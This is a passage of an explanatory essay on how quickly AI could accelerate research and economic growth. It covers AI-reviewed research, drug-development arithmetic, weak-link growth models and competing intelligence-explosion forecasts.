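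Kirgis and colleagues see a possible gap between judging research and producing it. If AI reviewers can recognise good research, companies could use their verdicts as a reward. These two cases can't show whether AI reviewers have that ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

The study's main weakness is its small size, although GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when the team gave it one of the questions. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. These biases could have lowered the grades somewhat, but they don't explain why the agents stopped exploring so early.

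Human verdicts would be a noisy reward too. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. Anthropic had similar trouble when it built TASTE, which tests whether AI can pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Although Anthropic looked for pairs on which researchers agreed, it estimates that a researcher would agree with the chosen answer only 77% of the time.

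### Sorting good ideas from bad ones

Opus 4.8 wrote both rejected papers, yet its efficiency on TasteVal was 0.84, close to that of the best experts. Newer models therefore don't explain why AI did so well on TasteVal and so badly with open questions. Every TasteVal experiment ended with a score that showed whether the last idea had helped, whereas an agent working on an open question had to decide for itself what would count as progress and when to abandon an approach.

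*TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research judgement, distinguishes choosing which problem to work on from choosing how to tackle it. AI seems to be better at the second than the first in other fields as well. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

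*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and other organisations. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was validation, since AI can easily produce many ideas but somebody has to discard the bad ones. A doctoral student said that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which. The student also said that models tend to learn what is typical.

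Others saw no such obstacle. One professor described AI research as an enormous search through the choices that affect a model, which AI could carry on with enough compute. These interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the rapid gains on TasteVal. But a year later John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a similar weakness in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), saying that research gets held up wherever models have worse judgement than people or can't check their own work well enough.

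Sorting ideas well matters a lot when compute is scarce. Suppose AI proposes 1,000 training methods, ten of which would work in a large model. A small-scale test that passes 90% of the good methods and 5% of the bad ones would let through nine good methods and about 50 bad ones. Finding the nine improvements would then take about 59 large training runs instead of 1,000, but most of the compute would still go to methods that fail. If the test passed only 1% of the bad methods, about 19 runs would be enough.

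AI can speed up progress without being good at every part of research. People can choose the problems and define the scores while AI runs the experiments, much as OpenAI's staff gave its model thousands of mathematics problems that others had posed. How much this helps depends on how much of AI progress comes from improving well-defined scores, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most of it does, AI could speed up research a great deal before it learns to ask good questions. If the largest gains come from noticing that researchers are working on the wrong problem, running more experiments will help much less.

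## How fast whole problems could be solved when the limits combine

Curing a disease or building a railway runs into several limits at once, so faster AI research would not be enough by itself. How much AI speeds up such projects depends on which steps it can shorten and how often people have to repeat the other steps.

### A ten-year drug programme

Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years: three of research, six of human trials and one of regulatory review. An AI that does the research 100 times faster finishes it in 11 days. The trials and the review take as long as before, so the whole programme still takes just over seven years. That is only 1.4 times faster, as Amdahl's law predicts.

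But most programmes fail. If each one takes *T* years and succeeds with probability *p*, a company that runs them one after another waits an average of *T*/*p* years for its first success.

| | Length of one programme | Chance of success | Average wait for a first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 years | 10% | 100 years |
| Research 100 times faster | 7 years | 10% | 70 years |
| Better choice of drugs | 10 years | 50% | 20 years |
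| Both | 7 years | 50% | 14 years |
| Both, with trials and review in half the time | 3.5 years | 50% | 7 years |

Choosing better drugs helps far more than doing the research faster. The numbers are invented, but regulators approve only about one in ten of the drugs that enter human trials. Many of the others fail because their target in the body turns out not to matter much for the disease. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics supported the choice of target. An AI could look for more genetic evidence in existing data, but a fivefold improvement would probably also take new experiments.

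The example leaves out parallel programmes, which greatly change the result. If 29 independent programmes start together, each with a 10% chance, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, and the wait is ten years instead of 100. With AI, five programmes give a 97% chance in seven years. So for a disease that many companies already work on, AI would cut the wait only from ten years to seven, and its main benefit would be needing five programmes instead of 29. The larger speed-up applies to neglected diseases, where one programme follows another, and to diseases where the programmes aren't really independent. Many Alzheimer's drugs, for example, targeted the same protein, amyloid, and failed one after another, so running more of them at once would have helped little.

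Failed programmes also tend to stop early. If each failure ended halfway through its trials, the average wait would be 64 years without AI and 10 with it, a similar ratio to the one in the table.

### Weak links in the economy

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to economic growth. He argues that growth will speed up greatly only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold production back, which he calls weak links. The idea comes partly from Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

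History offers some support for Jones's view. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports his observation that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, while electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Desktop computers are now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but growth has not sped up.

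Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost while everything else stayed the same. Output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where *s* is the share of the economy's costs that those tasks account for now, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. As with research labour and compute, a σ below 1 puts a ceiling on output.

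| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All thinking work (33%) | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 2.7 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, making thinking work free would raise output by just under a fifth, assuming the displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by nearly half in the same model. Retraining that many people would take years, so the lower figure may be a fair guide to the short run.

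Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation spreads. In American business as a whole, machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. If that continues, incomes in 2060 will be only 13% higher than on the present trend. In the computer industry, the gap has been 9.5 points a year. If machines improved that fast everywhere, growth would pass 6% a year by 2030, and income would become mathematically infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. They give caring for a confused patient through the night and rewiring an old building as examples of tasks that may need people for decades.

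### Whether automation can outrun the weak links

People who expect faster growth can accept that weak links exist. Suppose that each year AI halves the share of work that still needs people, and σ stays at 0.3. Output then grows by 35% a year under Jones and Tonetti's formula. If the halving stops when people still do 5% of the work, output levels off at 3.6 times its starting point. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks and whether it will eventually do all of them.

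*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Its model has two feedback loops. Discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of research elsewhere makes growth infinite within six years. A real economy can't grow infinitely, so the result suggests only that growth could become very fast under those assumptions.

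Coey (2026) raises further objections to Jones and Tonetti's model in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, but a task that holds back the whole economy becomes very profitable to automate, so companies would concentrate their research on it. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose number could grow much faster than the human population. Coey accepts that suggesting improvements is far easier than building a better model.

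These replies are strong where the bottleneck is a shortage of skilled people, because companies can eventually make more robots to do the work. But a six-year trial may have all the nurses and equipment it needs and still take six years because the disease develops slowly. The economic models assume that enough labour or machinery can complete any task, so they may be too optimistic about medicine. They may also be too pessimistic about shortages of workers such as electricians.

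### A century of progress in ten years

Amodei guesses that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He thinks that a large part of progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as gene editing or cheap genome sequencing that many biologists then use. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, and many could have come years earlier. This suggests to him that talent is scarcer than equipment, and that with a huge supply of AI talent, such discoveries could come ten times as often. He doesn't expect them to come 100 times as often, because experiments would still cause delays.

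The drug example shows what else this estimate needs. If trials and review still took seven years, one generation of drugs could reach patients within a decade, and nobody would have time to learn from its results and test another. Ordinary progress over a century would allow ten generations. Amodei's answer is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is proportional to

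1 / (size of the effect)²

so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. Recruiting them takes less time, and a large benefit may also show up sooner. This would help most with treatments that work dramatically, and least with those meant to prevent a disease decades later. Amodei's tenfold figure is an informed guess, and his company stands to gain if people believe it.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse reach a similar figure for technology in general. They start from the growth of research effort. Human effort grows by about 4% a year, while in early 2025 the number of AI workers of a given ability that companies could run was growing about 25-fold a year. More chips contributed a factor of 2.5 and lower running costs a factor of 10. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort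 would therefore grow far faster.

By a rough calculation, if human research effort grows 4% a year, people will do about 1,340 times as much research over the next century as they do in a year now. AI research effort that started equal to theirs and grew 25-fold a year would reach that total in 2.6 years. Researchers get in one another's way, so suppose that doubling their number makes discovery only 1.4 times faster. AI would still match the century's discoveries in less than four years. Its growth could therefore slow considerably, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, and still allow a century's progress in a decade.

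But the calculation covers only thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in fields such as mathematics and computational biology, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and particle physics. Their estimate of a century of progress in a decade is therefore an average, which could include several centuries of progress in mathematics and only twenty or thirty years' worth in treating diseases that develop slowly.

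They also expect decisions to lag behind technical work. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had all happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, but people would not have thought or negotiated any faster. A project that needs a new law or an international agreement could be delayed long after the engineers had finished.

### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. They treat inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt those products as separate steps. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took about forty years.

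They also doubt that greater intelligence would help as much as others expect. Noahpinion, an economics blog, quotes their view that people already come close to the best possible performance at many tasks, because outcomes depend so much on chance. They predict, for example, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections. The same post argues that AI could still transform production without being much wiser than people, because companies can copy it and it can take in far more data at once. This seems right for most industrial work, where results depend less on chance than elections do.

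In a published exchange with Cotra about what it would mean for an AI to be good at running a company, Narayanan argues that success in business is relative. If every firm uses the same AI, none gains an advantage from it, and people's jobs shift towards whatever AI still does badly. Cotra agrees that success is relative but points out that people could still become uncompetitive without AI. Firms might keep human chief executives who had to let AI make all the decisions.

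Cotra's main objection is that Narayanan asks when AI will have spread everywhere, which depends on the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts. The first drastic consequences could come much earlier, from whoever adopts AI first. Cotra fears that companies will use AI almost entirely to build better AI, so the outside world will notice little until a very capable system arrives.

The two agree on some evidence that could settle the matter. Narayanan said that it would substantially change his views if AI companies were letting AI lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money. By August 2026, AI was doing a quarter of Anthropic's research work with light supervision, which is a large step towards what Narayanan described. But this is one kind of work at one company, so it is weak evidence about how soon a hospital would do the same.

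### Limits that people can change

The six years of trials in the drug example depend partly on biology, such as how long a tumour takes to grow, and partly on people's decisions about how many trials a drug must pass, who may take part and how long a regulator has to read the results. In 2020, drug companies ran stages of their coronavirus vaccine trials side by side and manufactured doses before they knew the results. Regulators authorised the first of these vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a scheme to decide on some high-priority drugs in one or two months instead of ten to twelve.

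Rules can also tighten. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, the US Congress in 1962 required companies to prove that a drug works before selling it, which made trials longer and more expensive. A serious accident with an AI-designed drug could have the same effect, so a company that rushes its first products could slow down later ones.

The need for consent also limits speed. Researchers can test a vaccine within weeks by deliberately infecting healthy volunteers, as British scientists did with the coronavirus in 2021. Few people would volunteer if the disease were often fatal, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to let them. An AI that found a reliable treatment would make such trials safer, and so perhaps acceptable.

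Ownership can delay a project even when the knowledge it needs already exists. Noahpinion gives the example of Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors in ASML's chipmaking machines. Zeiss's skill consists of many small techniques that its employees often use without noticing, and nobody has written them all down. An AI might be able to learn them through cameras and sensors, but only with Zeiss's permission. Zeiss, like other firms that hold data, may refuse or keep the resulting AI for itself.

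Some of these limits slow careful people more than reckless ones. Cotra points out that regulation and customers' preferences won't hold back harmful uses of AI the way they hold back helpful ones. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to make a vaccine and give it to each person. Jones adds that weak links can make an attack easier, because damaging one essential part may stop the whole system.

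Forecasts about limits set by rules depend partly on politics. A government that wanted faster drug approval could have it within months, but it could not change how fast tumours grow. Some of the waiting that rules require would be worthwhile even if AI made everything else instant, because long trials have caught drugs that killed people.

### What current forecasts assume

Forecasters who disagree about dates often disagree about only one or two of these limits. The technologist Ramez Naam doubts that AI research can escape diminishing returns. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

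Naam's reasons, as Smith (2026) summarises them in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, are that AI can automate only short stretches of AI research, that each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the one before, and that further progress needs exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas do see one, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, Naam (2026) argues that running huge numbers of agents doesn't solve the problem either, because extra agents add speed but help much less with the hardest problems.

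Naam's estimate is much more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, even though the essay's main chart uses their model. They estimate a gain in research effort of 9% a point against a threshold of 15%, so the loop would need to be only 1.7 times stronger to reach it. If Naam's larger shortfall were due entirely to AI helping researchers less, the gain would be just 1.5–3% a point, and AI would have made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 points Cunningham and colleagues examined. METR's November report on Anthropic suggests that the true effect there is larger, and it weakens Naam's claim that nothing has accelerated. But Naam could still be right about diminishing returns, because a faster pace in one year doesn't show that it will keep increasing.

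Erdil shares some of these doubts. In the November debate that Patel hosted, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 10–20%. He doubts that AI could keep finding large enough improvements with the same chips and roughly the same real-world data. His median date for full automation is 2040, which still implies very fast change. He expects that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

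Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50%, unless the companies slow down substantially. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. His forecast assumes that, from then on, scarce compute will limit progress only mildly and the amount of data AI needs will fall quickly. If either assumption is wrong, AI research could be automated on his schedule without leading to an explosion.

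His colleagues at the AI Futures Project have also moved their forecasts earlier. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every contributor expected AI capable of replacing the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the contributor with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is a much bolder claim, because it leaves a year or less between automating AI research and mastering nearly everything else. AI would have almost no time for long practice in real jobs, so it would have to learn them from very little experience.

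These forecasts don't directly contradict Jones and Tonetti's, because they concern different events. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training code more efficient, from the broad abilities that most work requires. Narrow abilities could improve explosively inside a data centre while broad ones lagged behind, and politics and regulation could then delay the use of both. Even if Kokotajlo is right about 2027, a six-year drug trial that starts that year won't produce its results until 2033.
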